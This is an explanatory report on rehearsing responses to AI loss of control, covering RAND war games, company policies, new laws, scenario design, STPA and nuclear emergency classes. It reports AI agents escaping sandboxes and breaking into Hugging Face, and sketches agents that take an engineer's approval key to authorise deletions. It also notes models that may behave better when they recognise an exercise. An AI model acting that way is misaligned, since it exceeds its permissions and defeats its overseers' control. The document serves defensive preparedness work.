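The Robot Insurgency scenario is about a loss of control. It begins after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later, officials confirm that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computers around the world and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

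In all four games, the players most wanted to know who was responsible, because the most effective responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China had attacked, some players thought the United States should move forces to deter it around Taiwan. If the attackers were AI agents, the players wanted China's help in locking down networks and wished a private channel to Beijing already existed.

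The players also looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, which they called no-regret responses. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and preparing ways to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Hugging Face took similar steps on a smaller scale in July 2026.

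Shutting down computer-controlled machines was harder than the players expected. In every game, they doubted that the United States could order a wide shutdown, or that it would be wise to try. They wanted to switch off the most dangerous machines and leave the rest running, but nobody could tell them which machines were in use, which were vulnerable or who could turn them off. The government would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, and some of those companies are abroad. Some players suggested building in physical switches, in case the attackers had taken over the software. In two games, players discussed the risks that these switches would create for security and civil rights.

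Players in one game noticed that their whole response relied on telephones and networks that the agents had probably compromised, and they asked for a trusted means of communication that would keep working. Any organisation can easily check for this weakness before an emergency by asking whether staff could still reach each other if the failing AI system could read or block their usual messages.

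Two of the groups discussed what to ask of the public but could not agree. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others pointed out that civilians might wreck equipment the responders needed. Players in all four games wanted a way to strike back at the agents. They suggested measures ranging from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

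Smith and colleagues treat these wishes as a guide to what the government should prepare. That is reasonable up to a point, but the players could name a missing capability without having to find out whether something else would have worked. The researchers had also chosen to emphasise loss of control, so the demand for plans against rogue agents partly reflects the scenario the players were given. The players' experience varied too, and in one game nine of the 12 were junior analysts.

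RAND's games leave out the work of attribution, because the organisers give players the answer between the two halves. The one-week gap between the halves was realistic, since OpenAI and Hugging Face took about as long to establish whose agents had attacked, but players could not learn how to shorten it. The games also began with a briefing, so they could not test whether a warning would reach the people in charge.

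RAND plans to change later runs so that some players can identify the attacker quickly or receive a ready-made playbook to criticise. Comparing those runs with the earlier ones could show which additions change players' decisions. That would be stronger evidence than a list of what players asked for.

### What AI companies promise and what they describe

By 2025, twelve AI developers had published safety policies for their most capable models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each policy describes how the company will keep its models' risks at an acceptable level. The companies write the policies themselves and can revise them.

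Anthropic's policy as of May 2025 included incident readiness exercises. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) lists them beside mandatory risk assessments and an officer responsible for the policy, but does not explain what the exercises involve. Such a promise is hard for outsiders to check, because a company could keep it with either an hour's discussion among managers or a timed shutdown of a test system, which would show very different things about its readiness.

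Google DeepMind's policy was more specific about who approves a response. *All the Labs AI Safety Plans 2025 Edition* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes a passage under which bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council would review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The thresholds concern what a model is able to do, so the councils would usually have time to meet. They would have much less time if an agent had already broken into somebody else's computers. OpenAI's alert of 19 July 2026 arrived on a Sunday, and a company that depended on a council could use an exercise to test how long it would take to assemble one on a weekend, or who could act without it.

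In the summer of 2026, days after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, Calcalist reported, citing the Financial Times. The team had assessed the risks of OpenAI's models and developed ways to reduce them. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) connects the news with a delay to the company's Astra model. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's "critical" threshold.

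Neither change appears to have ended OpenAI's rehearsals. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying in October that OpenAI holds preparedness exercises in which teams "discuss and work through" a range of scenarios. Anthropic declined to comment. The wording suggests tabletop exercises, but it is unclear whether OpenAI held any before July or whether the on-call staff take part.

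Curi also found that executives at several AI companies were planning for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut people off from banks, the internet, electricity or water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months. Yet the planning centred on educating members of Congress so that the companies could influence the resulting laws. Explaining a disaster to politicians is part of handling it, but practising the explanation does not reduce the time it takes to stop an incident after an alert.

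Exercises also have to compete with other security work for money and attention. *AI Security Priorities* ranked possible projects with help from more than 20 leaders and specialists. Frameworks and playbooks for responding to incidents came third for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important. The agenda still listed AI-specific response exercises and tested playbooks as work to be done in July 2026.

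### What the laws ask for

Lawmakers have begun to address loss of control over AI in legislation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate. SB 53 and the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice together cover identifying and assessing the risk, responding to incidents and reporting them. Developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

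Developers' clearest duties are to publish safety frameworks and report incidents on time. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks, with reports due within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company can publish a framework that its staff have never practised, or report an incident on time after handling it badly.

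A short deadline may still push companies to rehearse. They have to decide what to tell the authorities within 72 hours, when they may not yet know what caused an incident or whether it is over. OpenAI took 30 days to notify the Australian government of its agent's intrusion. The intrusion may not have been legally reportable in either state, but a company that took a month has good reason to practise notifying authorities in three days, with lawyers and engineers in the same exercise.

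Of the bills, the AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to requiring a practical ability. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it within a week of OpenAI's disclosure in July. It would require the largest developers to keep the technical means to slow or shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security issue orders, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*. Curi reports that some in the industry support a required switch, but that some experts doubt anyone could turn off every AI system. The developer of an open-weight model cannot shut down the copies that other people run.

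A switch can help a developer stop the models it controls, but it may not work, as when OpenAI's automatic stop did not trigger in September. A regulator who wanted assurance that a switch works would have to see the developer use it under conditions the developer had not set up in its own favor.

### Shutdowns, surprise starts and measured times

Players in these public exercises discussed shutting systems down, but none had to do it, so the exercises did not resolve the doubts RAND's players had about targeted shutdowns. Companies may run shutdown drills in private. The best public evidence that a developer can stop its models broadly is OpenAI's pause in September, though the agent that caused the alarm was no longer running by then. Stopping a system that is still copying itself or damaging records would be a harder test. Staff could safely try a version of it on an isolated copy, with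 a harmless program standing in for the agent.

The players also knew that a crisis was coming, so they did not have to detect it themselves. An unannounced exercise could test the kind of judgement that OpenAI's on-call staff made in June 2026, but staff who believed the alarm was real might cut off customers or call the police. A few people would have to know it was an exercise and be ready to intervene.

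RAND's notetakers recorded the issues that players raised and the plans they wanted, which suits a study of policy. The game could not have produced useful timings because it jumped ahead a week between briefings. A company needs to know how many minutes pass between an alert and a decision, and between the decision and the last copy of the model stopping.

The available figures come from real failures. OpenAI acted faster in September than in July, but this may not be a sign of progress, because the July agents were part of a large hacking test and only one agent was involved in September. Repeated drills on the same task would give a fairer comparison.

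## Writing a scenario when the cause is unknown

Planners usually begin a scenario by choosing a cause, such as a stolen password or a faulty update, and then work forwards to the damage. In a field with many past accidents, they can copy one. For AI, starting with the cause limits the exercise to causes that somebody has already thought of. Planners can also start with the harm they most want to avoid and work backwards, deciding what responders would see as that harm develops. They then choose the cause last or leave it unspecified.

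### Working backwards from the harm

The planners first describe the harm without naming a cause. For example, they write "a customer permanently loses its records" rather than "a hacker deletes a customer's records", which would limit the exercise to one kind of attack.

The planners then list the safeguards that would have to fail before the harm could happen. For the lost records, these might be the limits on what an AI agent may delete, the rule that a person must approve large deletions, the alerts for unusual activity, and the backup copies. For each safeguard, the planners ask who would first see a sign that it had failed. An agent that exceeds its permissions probably leaves a line in a log, but a broken backup may give no sign until somebody tries to restore from it.

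Planners pick two or three of these failures and write down what each would look like to the people on duty. An engineer might notice an unfamiliar account name, or take a call from an annoyed customer, before anyone knows that an intruder has got in.

The planners look for causes only after they have chosen the signs. They need at least two causes that would produce all the same signs but call for different repairs. If they can find only one, participants could work out the cause from the signs, so the signs need changing. As an easy check, a colleague who has not worked on the scenario can read the signs and guess the cause.

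Planners can leave the cause open to the end, as RAND did in its Cyber Surprise games, or draw one at random shortly before play. Leaving it open suits a discussion, but in an exercise that runs in real time, players will ask for evidence that nobody has prepared, and controllers who improvise may contradict each other. With a random draw, planners write out beforehand what a thorough search would find under each cause. If only one controller knows which cause was drawn, the others cannot steer players towards it. If several teams take part, they can all see the same events in the first hour but face different causes, so the organisers can see whether a good start depended on a lucky guess.

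Most injects should fit every cause on the planners' list. A few should mislead, because real evidence does, as OpenAI's on-call staff may have found in June 2026. The fairest misleading inject is a true fact that suggests a wrong conclusion, such as unrelated maintenance on the night of the failure. If controllers lie while posing as a trusted colleague, players may stop trusting the exercise.

Finally, the planners choose a point in the scenario at which the written plan can no longer be followed. For example, the manager who must approve it might be on a flight, or the shutdown tool might run on the system that has failed. This should happen after players have started using the plan, because otherwise they cannot notice the problem.

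### Finding failures without looking for broken parts

A planner who lists safeguards from memory will miss some. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and defence, is a more systematic way to find them. A complex system can do harm even when every component works as designed, for example because one team acts on outdated information about what another is doing. STPA analysts therefore study commands and the information on which people or machines base them, whereas analysts using older methods often look for components that might break.

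The analysis has four stages:

1. The analysts name the outcomes they want to prevent, which STPA calls losses, and the hazards, meaning the conditions that would lead to a loss if circumstances were bad enough.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
3. For each command, they ask how it could become unsafe. Perhaps nobody gives it when it is needed, or somebody gives it when it does harm. It might come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or not long enough.
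4. They work out why each unsafe command might happen. These explanations are the loss scenarios.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) tries STPA on an imagined AI company whose researchers use an agent they cannot fully trust. The loss it considers is the agent stealing the company's secret code. One of the commands it examines is the order to shut the agent down. The team responsible could fail to give the order while code was leaving the company, give it when nothing had happened, give it too late, or keep the agent switched off long after fixing the problem.

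Mylius then asked why a shutdown might come late. In the resulting loss scenario, the staff detect the attempted theft but let the agent finish urgent research because competitors are close behind. They believe closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff have no authority to overrule the research leaders. The alarm and the off switch both work, so a search for broken parts would probably have found nothing wrong. In other scenarios, a software bug leaves part of the agent's memory in place after a reset, or the agent persuades a human auditor to approve dangerous work.

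Mylius suggests that companies could share loss scenarios with governments for use in tabletop exercises and simulations. A loss scenario is easy to turn into an exercise, because the unsafe command is the decision the exercise tests and the reasons behind it become injects. To test for a late shutdown, a controller can play a research director who phones in the middle of the emergency and asks for one more hour. For the memory fault, the players could get a message that the reset succeeded, then a log in which the agent refers to something it should have forgotten. The planners don't need to decide whether a bug or a hidden file preserved the memory.

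The evidence that STPA finds what other methods miss is encouraging but limited. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but that judgement was made with hindsight and concerns reliability, not exercises. The AI example is a demonstration on paper. It started from 18 hazards drawn from an existing threat model, so it widened the search within a danger that specialists had already recognised. A team with little time could apply the four questions to just one command, the order to stop, and still get several usable scenarios.

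### Why nuclear exercises have to vary

Operators of US nuclear power stations have held large emergency exercises for decades, and their scenarios gradually became alike. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described the problem in the Federal Register (2011). Operators had learned what evaluators expected and designed each exercise so that evaluators could watch every important task. Almost all of the main exercises, held every two years, therefore followed the same pattern. Staff were not allowed to fix the fault before radioactive material escaped. The emergency rose step by step through the emergency classes, which rank emergencies by severity. The release began only after staff had declared the highest class, and it always stopped before the exercise ended.

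Real reactor accidents were unlikely to go this way. The NRC worried that the scenarios "preconditioned" staff, who might wait for the next escalation or assume that a release was inevitable when they could still prevent it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it also noticed that the usual scenarios left out many problems that an armed attack could cause. Staff might have to shelter from gunfire, repair crews might be unable to reach the damage, and the local police might have to direct evacuation traffic while fighting the attackers.

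In 2006 the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told their staff to develop scenarios with radioactive releases ranging from little or none to large, and the resulting rule took effect in December 2011. Plant operators must now cover a range of scenarios in each eight-year cycle. *Exercise Evaluation* (2016), the NRC's guide for its inspectors, lists them. One involves an attack. Another starts in one of the two highest emergency classes or reaches it within 30 minutes, so staff cannot count on a slow build-up. A third has no release, or one too small to require anyone outside the plant to evacuate or take shelter.

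A scenario with little or no release is useful because staff who had only rehearsed disasters might recommend an evacuation too readily, and evacuations hurt people too. An AI company could include a false alarm, or a fault that the first response fully contains. Players would then have to decide when to stand down, which they never practise if every scenario ends in catastrophe.

The inspectors' guide also has rules that AI planners could adopt almost unchanged. An exercise may repeat at most one of the preset conditions that triggered a declaration in the previous exercise. The operator may not reuse a scenario from the past two years, and should vary which equipment fails and how. The opening conditions must not contain obvious clues to what will break. As far as possible, players must "earn" information by asking or measuring. Some simulated repairs must succeed, which is sensible because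 a team that fails at everything mostly learns that its efforts are pointless.

The NRC based the change on what it had seen in exercises and on comments from operators and officials. It did not report data showing that staff trained on the old pattern performed worse in real events. Its rule also varies scenarios within a family of accidents that engineers understand well, which is easier than the task facing AI planners.

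The requirements may soon loosen. In July 2026, the NRC proposed in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) to let operators of any type of reactor choose performance-based emergency planning instead of the detailed rules. The agency originally wrote those rules, which include the exercise requirements, for large water-cooled reactors.

### What pilots learn from predictable training

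Casner, Geven and Williams tested the effect of predictability more directly in a 2013 study, summarised in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots through emergencies in a realistic simulator. The pilots took longer to respond to unexpected emergencies, and had trouble applying procedures they had learned and practised in sessions where they knew what was coming.

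That study showed a weakness in predictable training but did not test a remedy. Researchers in the Netherlands tested one in an experiment published in 2018. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light propeller aircraft with two engines, a type most of them rarely dealt with at work. Each pilot flew 14 practice runs, about 30 minutes in all, with the same kinds of failure, in either an engine or the rudder. The ten pilots in the predictable group knew before each run what would fail, and they practised one kind of failure several times before moving to the next. Before each new pair of runs, the other ten knew only that something would go wrong. The researchers mixed the kinds of failure for this group and varied details such as the timing of the failure, the side affected and the wind.

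All the pilots then flew a surprise test at a different airport. One engine began to lose power during the take-off run, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nobody had practised this combination or landing with it, but pilots could manage by applying what they had learned about speed and uneven thrust. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four in the predictable group lost control in the air, and three of them made the problem worse by adding power.

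A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few pilots. Inexperience does not explain the predictable group's result, because the researchers had moved three of the more experienced pilots into it to balance the two groups. But the test came soon after a single short practice session, and nobody knows whether the advantage would have lasted for months. The pilots who had varied practice also took longer to identify some failures during training, so an observer who judged the groups by their practice sessions might have wrongly preferred the predictable practice.

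The second surprise in the same experiment matters more for AI. During another flight, the speed indicator began to show too low a speed. Neither group had practised anything like this, and the two did about equally well. The pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice seems to have improved the pilots' grasp of the problems they had practised, including new combinations of them, without making them better at handling surprises in general. Ten pilots per group might be too few to reveal a small general benefit.

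Later evidence is mixed. Another simulator experiment compared two ways of training pilots to recover from stalls, in which the wings lose lift. Pilots with the more dynamic training tended to recognise stalls better, but the difference in performance was not significant, and they felt more time pressure than the others when a stall surprised them. The researchers suspected that practice at the pilots' own pace differed too sharply from real events, whose pace pilots cannot choose. Their experiment compared different methods from the Dutch one, so it neither confirms nor refutes the Dutch result. But it suggests caution about tabletop exercises, in which participants usually move at the pace of their discussion.

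### Who plays the AI system

In a discussion exercise, the leader can describe what the AI system did. When players act in real time, something has to determine how the system responds, such as whether it tries another route into a network after they cut one off.

A person in a separate room can play the AI system and decide what it does. This needs no technical preparation, and the person can adapt to moves the planners did not foresee and stop the moment anyone asks. But nobody at a keyboard could match the pace of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A human player will also tend to give the system human motives, such as revenge or fear of being switched off, and the other participants may learn to look for those motives.

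A script gives every team the same events in the same order, which makes it easier to compare teams. It also lets planners prepare long, realistic logs. But a script doesn't respond to what players do, so the system may keep deleting files from a machine that they have already unplugged. Nuclear planners have the same problem, and the NRC asks inspectors to check that equipment does not keep working in the scenario after it has lost its power supply. Planners can write branches for the most likely moves and have a controller respond to the others.

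The third option is to connect a live AI model and let it act. The model works at full speed, leaves real logs and may do something no planner thought of, which is unlikely with a script or a colleague who helped write the scenario. This realism could be very useful for practising technical containment.

An AI model that recognises the exercise may behave better than it would in a real emergency, and planners may not be able to tell whether it has. The same doubt already applies to the replays of the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test. If planners instead instruct the model to act like a system out of control, it may refuse, and if it complies, its behaviour will partly reflect their instructions. Every run will also be different, which makes teams harder to compare.

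The model could also do real damage, since several of the 2026 incidents began as tests. A live exercise needs an isolated network with no real customer data or working credentials, and somebody should check that no invented name belongs to a real organisation. One controller should only watch the model, and should be able to cut it off without relying on the players or the network they are defending. These precautions may not be enough for the most capable models, since OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes in July.

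For most companies, a mixture is probably better. Technical staff can run a model in isolation some weeks beforehand, then save and check its logs. During the exercise, the players work from those logs while a person decides how the system reacts. This gives the players realistic evidence without running a live agent while staff are busy with the exercise.

### A worked example

Suppose a company runs AI agents that look after databases for 300 business customers, including a group of medical clinics that opens at 08:00 on Monday. The harm to avoid is customers permanently losing records they need. Agents may make large deletions only if an engineer approves them with a digital key, and staff can restore lost data from backups. In the scenario, the approval rule fails and the backups are at risk. The alerts work, but they make the problem look minor.

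The planners prepare two possible causes. In one, an intruder has stolen a senior engineer's login and is directing the agents. In the other, agents instructed to cut storage costs have found the engineer's approval key in a settings file and begun approving deletions themselves. The company would have to close the intruder's way in and replace staff logins in the first case, and change the agents' instructions, move its keys and check whether its other agents do the same in the second.

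| Time | What players learn | How each cause explains it | Action the planners hope for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:00 | The duty engineer gets a low-priority alert: agents have shortened the storage time of backups for 14 customers | Intruder: to prevent recovery. Agents: to save space | Note the time and find out which customers |
| 05:10 | A calendar notice mentions backup maintenance tonight (misleading) | Coincidence under both | Compare the customer lists, which do not match |
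| 05:25 | The deletion log lists 40 large deletions approved by the senior engineer since 04:50 | Intruder: stolen login. Agents: key from the settings file | Phone the senior engineer and wake a manager |
| 05:35 | The senior engineer, just woken, approved nothing | Fits both | Revoke the key and consider stopping all agents |
| 05:50 | The clinics' night desk reports that Monday's appointments have vanished | Intruder: sabotage. Agents: mistook them for duplicates | Declare an emergency |
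| 06:00 | If players revoked only the one key, deletions resume under a new key created at 04:55 | Intruder: a spare. Agents: a way to avoid waiting | Suspend every agent and revoke all their access |
| 06:20 | The sales director asks to keep one large customer's agents running for a product launch | Fits both | Someone with authority refuses |
| 06:40 | The security team finds that the senior engineer's account logged in from abroad last week | Intruder: the theft. Agents: the engineer was on holiday | Keep both explanations open |
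| 07:00 | The recovery plan tells staff to have the agents restore the databases | Fits both | Restore by hand, clinics first |
| 07:30 | A journalist asks whether the company's AI has gone rogue | Fits both | Confirm the problem without guessing at the cause |
| 07:50 | The chief executive asks when the agents can restart | The answer depends on the cause | Say what evidence a restart needs |

The plan stops working at 07:00 because the company's recovery instructions were written for a situation in which the agents are available. Two engineers can restore perhaps a few databases by hand before 08:00, so somebody has to decide who waits. The clinics' opening time keeps up the time pressure. Limited fuel had the same effect in a simulator study of startled airline crews described by the Flight Safety Foundation. The crews left a holding pattern with about 55 minutes of fuel, and then a landing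 gear warning forced them to abandon their approach.

The planners hold back a prompt and a piece of evidence. If nobody has opened the deletion log by 05:35, the senior engineer phones in to ask about a string of approval emails. The evidence is the cloud provider's records of where the agents' commands came from, which would show which cause is the right one. The provider, played by the one controller who knows which cause was drawn, takes an hour to supply them. Players who ask by 06:40 have the records before the chief executive calls. Those who never ask must say what they still need to find out, which is reasonable at that hour but would not be by Monday afternoon.

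None of the actions planners hope to see before 07:50 should require players to know the cause. If one does, the scenario has probably become a puzzle about the intruder. Planners can also use the same opening for a false alarm. In that version, the senior engineer says at 05:35 that she approved the deletions as part of a clean-up the customers had ordered, and the players have to confirm this and stand down without annoying 14 customers.

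### The limits of the planners' imagination

Planners who work backwards are still limited by their own imagination. They choose the harm, the safeguards and the signs, and both causes in the example are familiar. A sceptic could fairly ask how such an exercise prepares anyone for a failure path that nobody has thought of.

A scenario can be useful without containing the next real cause, as long as it requires some of the same actions as the real failure. The 9 pilots who landed safely had not rehearsed that emergency, but they had practised its elements in varied forms and could combine them. Similarly, staff who have suspended agents, phoned a customer and restored data by hand in several different exercises should be better prepared when an unforeseen fault requires the same actions.

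The pilots' second surprise shows the limits of this reply, because varied practice gave them no clear advantage against a fault unrelated to anything they had practised. By analogy, an exercise about deleted records would do little to prepare a company whose AI system was gradually gaining influence over its decisions, since there might never be a moment when someone had to revoke a key. The analogy is loose, but it is a reason to vary the kind of harm as well as the cause.

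Planners can also take ideas from real incidents, since few of them would have invented a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. They can also choose at random which two safeguards fail. Four safeguards make six possible pairs, and the planners will probably dismiss at least one pair as impossible. Explaining why may reveal an assumption that nobody has checked. AI models could propose further causes, and Mylius expects a structured analysis to make it easier to delegate parts of the work to them, though their suggestions may resemble the published scenarios they learned from.

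The players can also suggest causes. After the exercise, but before revealing the answer, the controllers can ask them for a third cause that fits everything they saw. In the example, a player might suggest that a customer's own AI agent had been sending instructions to the company's agents. If the evidence doesn't rule that out, the planners can add it to the next draw, and the company should check before then whether its product allows it.

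## Declaring an emergency from the state of the safeguards

In the database exercise, the players have to declare an emergency at about 05:50, before anyone can say whether an intruder or the company's own agents deleted the records. A real duty engineer would have good reasons to wait, because the next log might show the cause and they would have to justify stopping a customer's service for nothing. Nuclear power stations have a well-developed way to handle this problem. Their operators can declare an emergency based on how many of the plant's safeguards have failed or are under threat, whatever the cause.

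### Emergency classes and their triggers

An *emergency class* is one of a few ranked levels of emergency, each tied to planned actions. US nuclear plants have four:

- **Notification of Unusual Event:** plant staff come to a state of readiness.
- **Alert:** emergency personnel stand ready, and outside authorities receive current information about the plant.
- **Site Area Emergency:** the plant staffs its response centres and sends out monitoring teams, and the people who would run an evacuation go to their posts.
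- **General Emergency:** the authorities begin protective actions for the public that they chose beforehand.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, publishes a guide that operators adapt to their own plants. A 2022 draft of the current edition, *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*, describes three kinds of trigger. An event-based trigger is a specific occurrence, such as an earthquake or a release of toxic gas. A symptom-based trigger is a measurement outside its limits, such as the temperature of the reactor core. With a barrier-based trigger, operators use measurements to judge how much of the plant's protection remains.

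An AI company could use all three. Its event trigger might be a report of a break-in at a data centre, and its symptom trigger might be an unusual volume of outgoing data. But planners can list only the events they think of, and a single measurement may have an innocent explanation. Counting barriers avoids the first problem and reduces the second.

### The barrier rule

A *barrier* is a safeguard that, while intact, prevents serious harm by itself. A reactor has three. The fuel cladding is the metal tubing around the fuel, the coolant system is the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment is the strong structure around both. For each barrier, operators compare readings with thresholds set in advance and decide whether there is a *loss*, meaning that the barrier has failed, or a *potential loss*, meaning that something threatens it. This *barrier-based criterion*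 then gives the class:

| Class | State of the barriers |
|---|---|
| Alert | Any loss or any potential loss of either the fuel cladding or the coolant system |
| Site Area Emergency | Loss or potential loss of any two barriers |
| General Emergency | Loss of any two barriers, and loss or potential loss of the third |

Containment counts for less than the other two barriers. Damage to containment alone does not trigger an Alert under this rule, because the radioactive material is still inside the fuel and the coolant system. Unusual Events have separate triggers. The rule applies only while the reactor is running or still hot.

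An operator who sees the coolant system failing can declare an emergency without knowing whether a worn pipe, a colleague's mistake or sabotage is responsible. Operators can also declare one before anyone outside the plant is harmed. If the cladding and coolant system have failed and the containment is under threat, they declare a General Emergency, even when the projected radiation doses would justify only a Site Area Emergency. The Nuclear Energy Institute designed the rule this way so that protection of the public can start while the radioactive material is still inside the plant.

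The final edition came out in September 2024. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 99-01 Revision 7 Change Summary* (2024) lists no change to the barrier rule from the previous edition, but several revisions to the readings that count as a loss. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts the new edition as a way for operators to meet its requirements.

### Readings that cannot be determined

In a boiling-water reactor, the water level shows whether the fuel is covered. If staff cannot restore the level to the top of the fuel and keep it there, they count a loss of the coolant system and a potential loss of the cladding, which together make a Site Area Emergency, the second-highest class. The same threshold applies if the level "cannot be determined", and the final edition kept those words. A crew that doesn't know the water level must therefore declare a Site Area Emergency, even though the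 fuel may be safe.

The Nuclear Energy Institute reasons that losing the ability to tell whether the core is being cooled is itself a serious challenge to the cladding. The person in charge should also consider declaring a potential loss of the cladding or the coolant system whenever nobody can monitor its condition. Missing information therefore counts as evidence of danger, though in an emergency it is usually a reason to wait, and the staff need a reading to justify a lower emergency class.

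Not every broken gauge justifies declaring an emergency. Missing information matters most when it concerns what keeps people safe, or when something else is already going wrong. The previous edition required an Unusual Event if the control room unexpectedly lost important indications for 15 minutes. The Nuclear Energy Institute removed that trigger because plants have procedures for handling such a fault without their emergency plans. The loss now leads to an Alert if it coincides with an emergency shutdown or the start of emergency cooling. While the plant is shut down, losing every reading of both coolant temperature and water level for 15 minutes is still enough by itself to declare an emergency.

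The draft also advises against thresholds such as "off-scale low", because staff may be unable to tell an extreme reading from a broken instrument. AI planners could likewise avoid using an empty activity log as a threshold, since the agent may have done nothing or the logging may have stopped. A better threshold would rely on a regular test entry, whose absence would show that the log had failed.

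### The 15-minute limit and the director's judgement

Nuclear operators must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after staff have indications that a threshold has been crossed. This leaves time to check a second instrument but not to investigate at length. If a threshold depends on an analysis, the 15 minutes begin when the result arrives, but the plant must be able to produce it within a reasonable time.

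The Nuclear Energy Institute warns operators not to treat the limit as a grace period in which to repair the fault and avoid a declaration. If an operator quickly corrects the condition before the declaration is complete, no declaration is required, but staff may not delay the assessment in the hope that the condition will be corrected. When a threshold requires a condition to last for some time, staff should declare an emergency as soon as they expect it to last that long. Staff at real plants have sometimes declared late despite these rules.

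Thresholds can't cover everything, so the tables also contain a judgement clause. For each barrier, the emergency director may declare a loss or potential loss based on any condition that, in the director's opinion, indicates one. A separate provision allows the declaration of any emergency class whose general definition fits the situation. The final edition names the shift manager as well as the emergency director in that provision, which makes it clear that the person in charge overnight can use it.

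An AI company would need both thresholds and a judgement clause. Thresholds stop a reluctant manager from arguing that the evidence is incomplete. The judgement clause lets a manager declare an emergency over something alarming that the planners missed, but it is only useful if the person on duty can use it without first waking an executive for approval.

The draft also uses elapsed time to decide when to escalate, which would otherwise take a difficult calculation. If a shut-down plant has declared a Site Area Emergency because it is losing the water over its fuel, and the condition lasts 60 minutes, staff declare a General Emergency. The fixed hour is meant to balance the risks of acting too early and too late. An AI company could similarly raise the emergency class if agents were still outside their limits an hour after the first declaration.

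### Three barriers for an AI system

No AI developer or regulator appears to have published a scheme that counts barriers in this way. The table below is an illustration of what one might contain, using three barriers:

- **Isolation** consists of the limits that keep a system inside its assigned computers, accounts and tasks.
- **The ability to see and stop** covers monitoring, logs and the means to halt every running copy.
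- **The outer perimeter** protects the company's networks and its stored weights, the files that contain a trained model and allow someone to run it.

| Barrier | Potential loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A system tries to get past its limits by a route the written plan does not allow, or staff find an open gap in the limits | A system has reached a network, account or machine outside its limits, whether or not it obtained anything, or has made changes nobody authorised |
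| Ability to see and stop | Monitoring that a run depends on has failed, or a stop takes longer than the time set for it | A copy keeps running after the order to stop, staff cannot list every copy, or a system can enter the monitoring tools |
| Outer perimeter | Someone unidentified controls a machine or login that leads to the internet, to customers or to stored weights | A system has entered another organisation's computers, or weights have left the company |

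If staff can't tell within 15 minutes whether a barrier has failed, they treat it as potentially lost. The emergency classes then follow the nuclear rule, with isolation replacing the cladding and the ability to see and stop the model replacing the coolant system. The loss or potential loss of either one is an *alert*, and staff give the facts to a named manager who has the power to stop the run. The loss or potential loss of any two barriers is a *company emergency*, and the company halts every run of that kind. If two barriers are lost and the third is lost or potentially lost, it is a *general emergency*, and the company stops the model everywhere and contacts the authorities and any organisation at risk.

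The thresholds concern what a system has reached or changed, regardless of what it intended. In the database exercise, the senior engineer says at 05:35 that she approved none of the deletions. Isolation has failed whether an intruder is directing the agents or they found the approval key themselves, and the 15-minute limit expires at 05:50. If deletions resume at 06:00 after staff have revoked the key, the attempt to stop the agents has also failed, so two barriers have failed. The players can reach these conclusions without deciding which explanation is correct.

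Staff should count a confirmed theft of the model's weights against all three barriers, which makes it a general emergency immediately. The company can neither see nor stop a copy on a thief's computer, and the thief can remove the model's limits. This is stricter than the nuclear rule, under which damage to the outermost barrier alone does not bring an alert.

Different people should also choose the same emergency class from the same evidence, as the Nuclear Energy Institute expects of different plants facing similar events. The company can easily check this by giving two duty engineers the same logs in separate rooms and comparing their answers. If they disagree, the wording of a threshold probably needs changing.

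### The July 2026 break-in under the rule

The next table applies the illustrative thresholds to the break-in at Hugging Face, using what OpenAI's staff are known to have seen on each date.

| Date (2026) | Barriers, on what OpenAI's staff knew | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees an agent online against the rules | Isolation lost | Alert |
| 27 June: on-call staff trace an alert to the hacking test | Isolation at least potentially lost, unless staff could show otherwise | Alert |
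| 5 July: someone has taken over the package service | Isolation lost, perimeter potentially lost | Company emergency |
| 7–8 July: the tests restart | No new signs, but nobody has shown that isolation would hold | Company emergency continues |
| 11–13 July: agents enter Hugging Face | No new signs at OpenAI. In fact isolation and the perimeter had failed, and agents were running unseen | Unchanged on the evidence, general emergency in fact |
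| 16 July: Hugging Face announces an attack by unidentified agents | No threshold newly met, though the judgement clause might apply | Unchanged |
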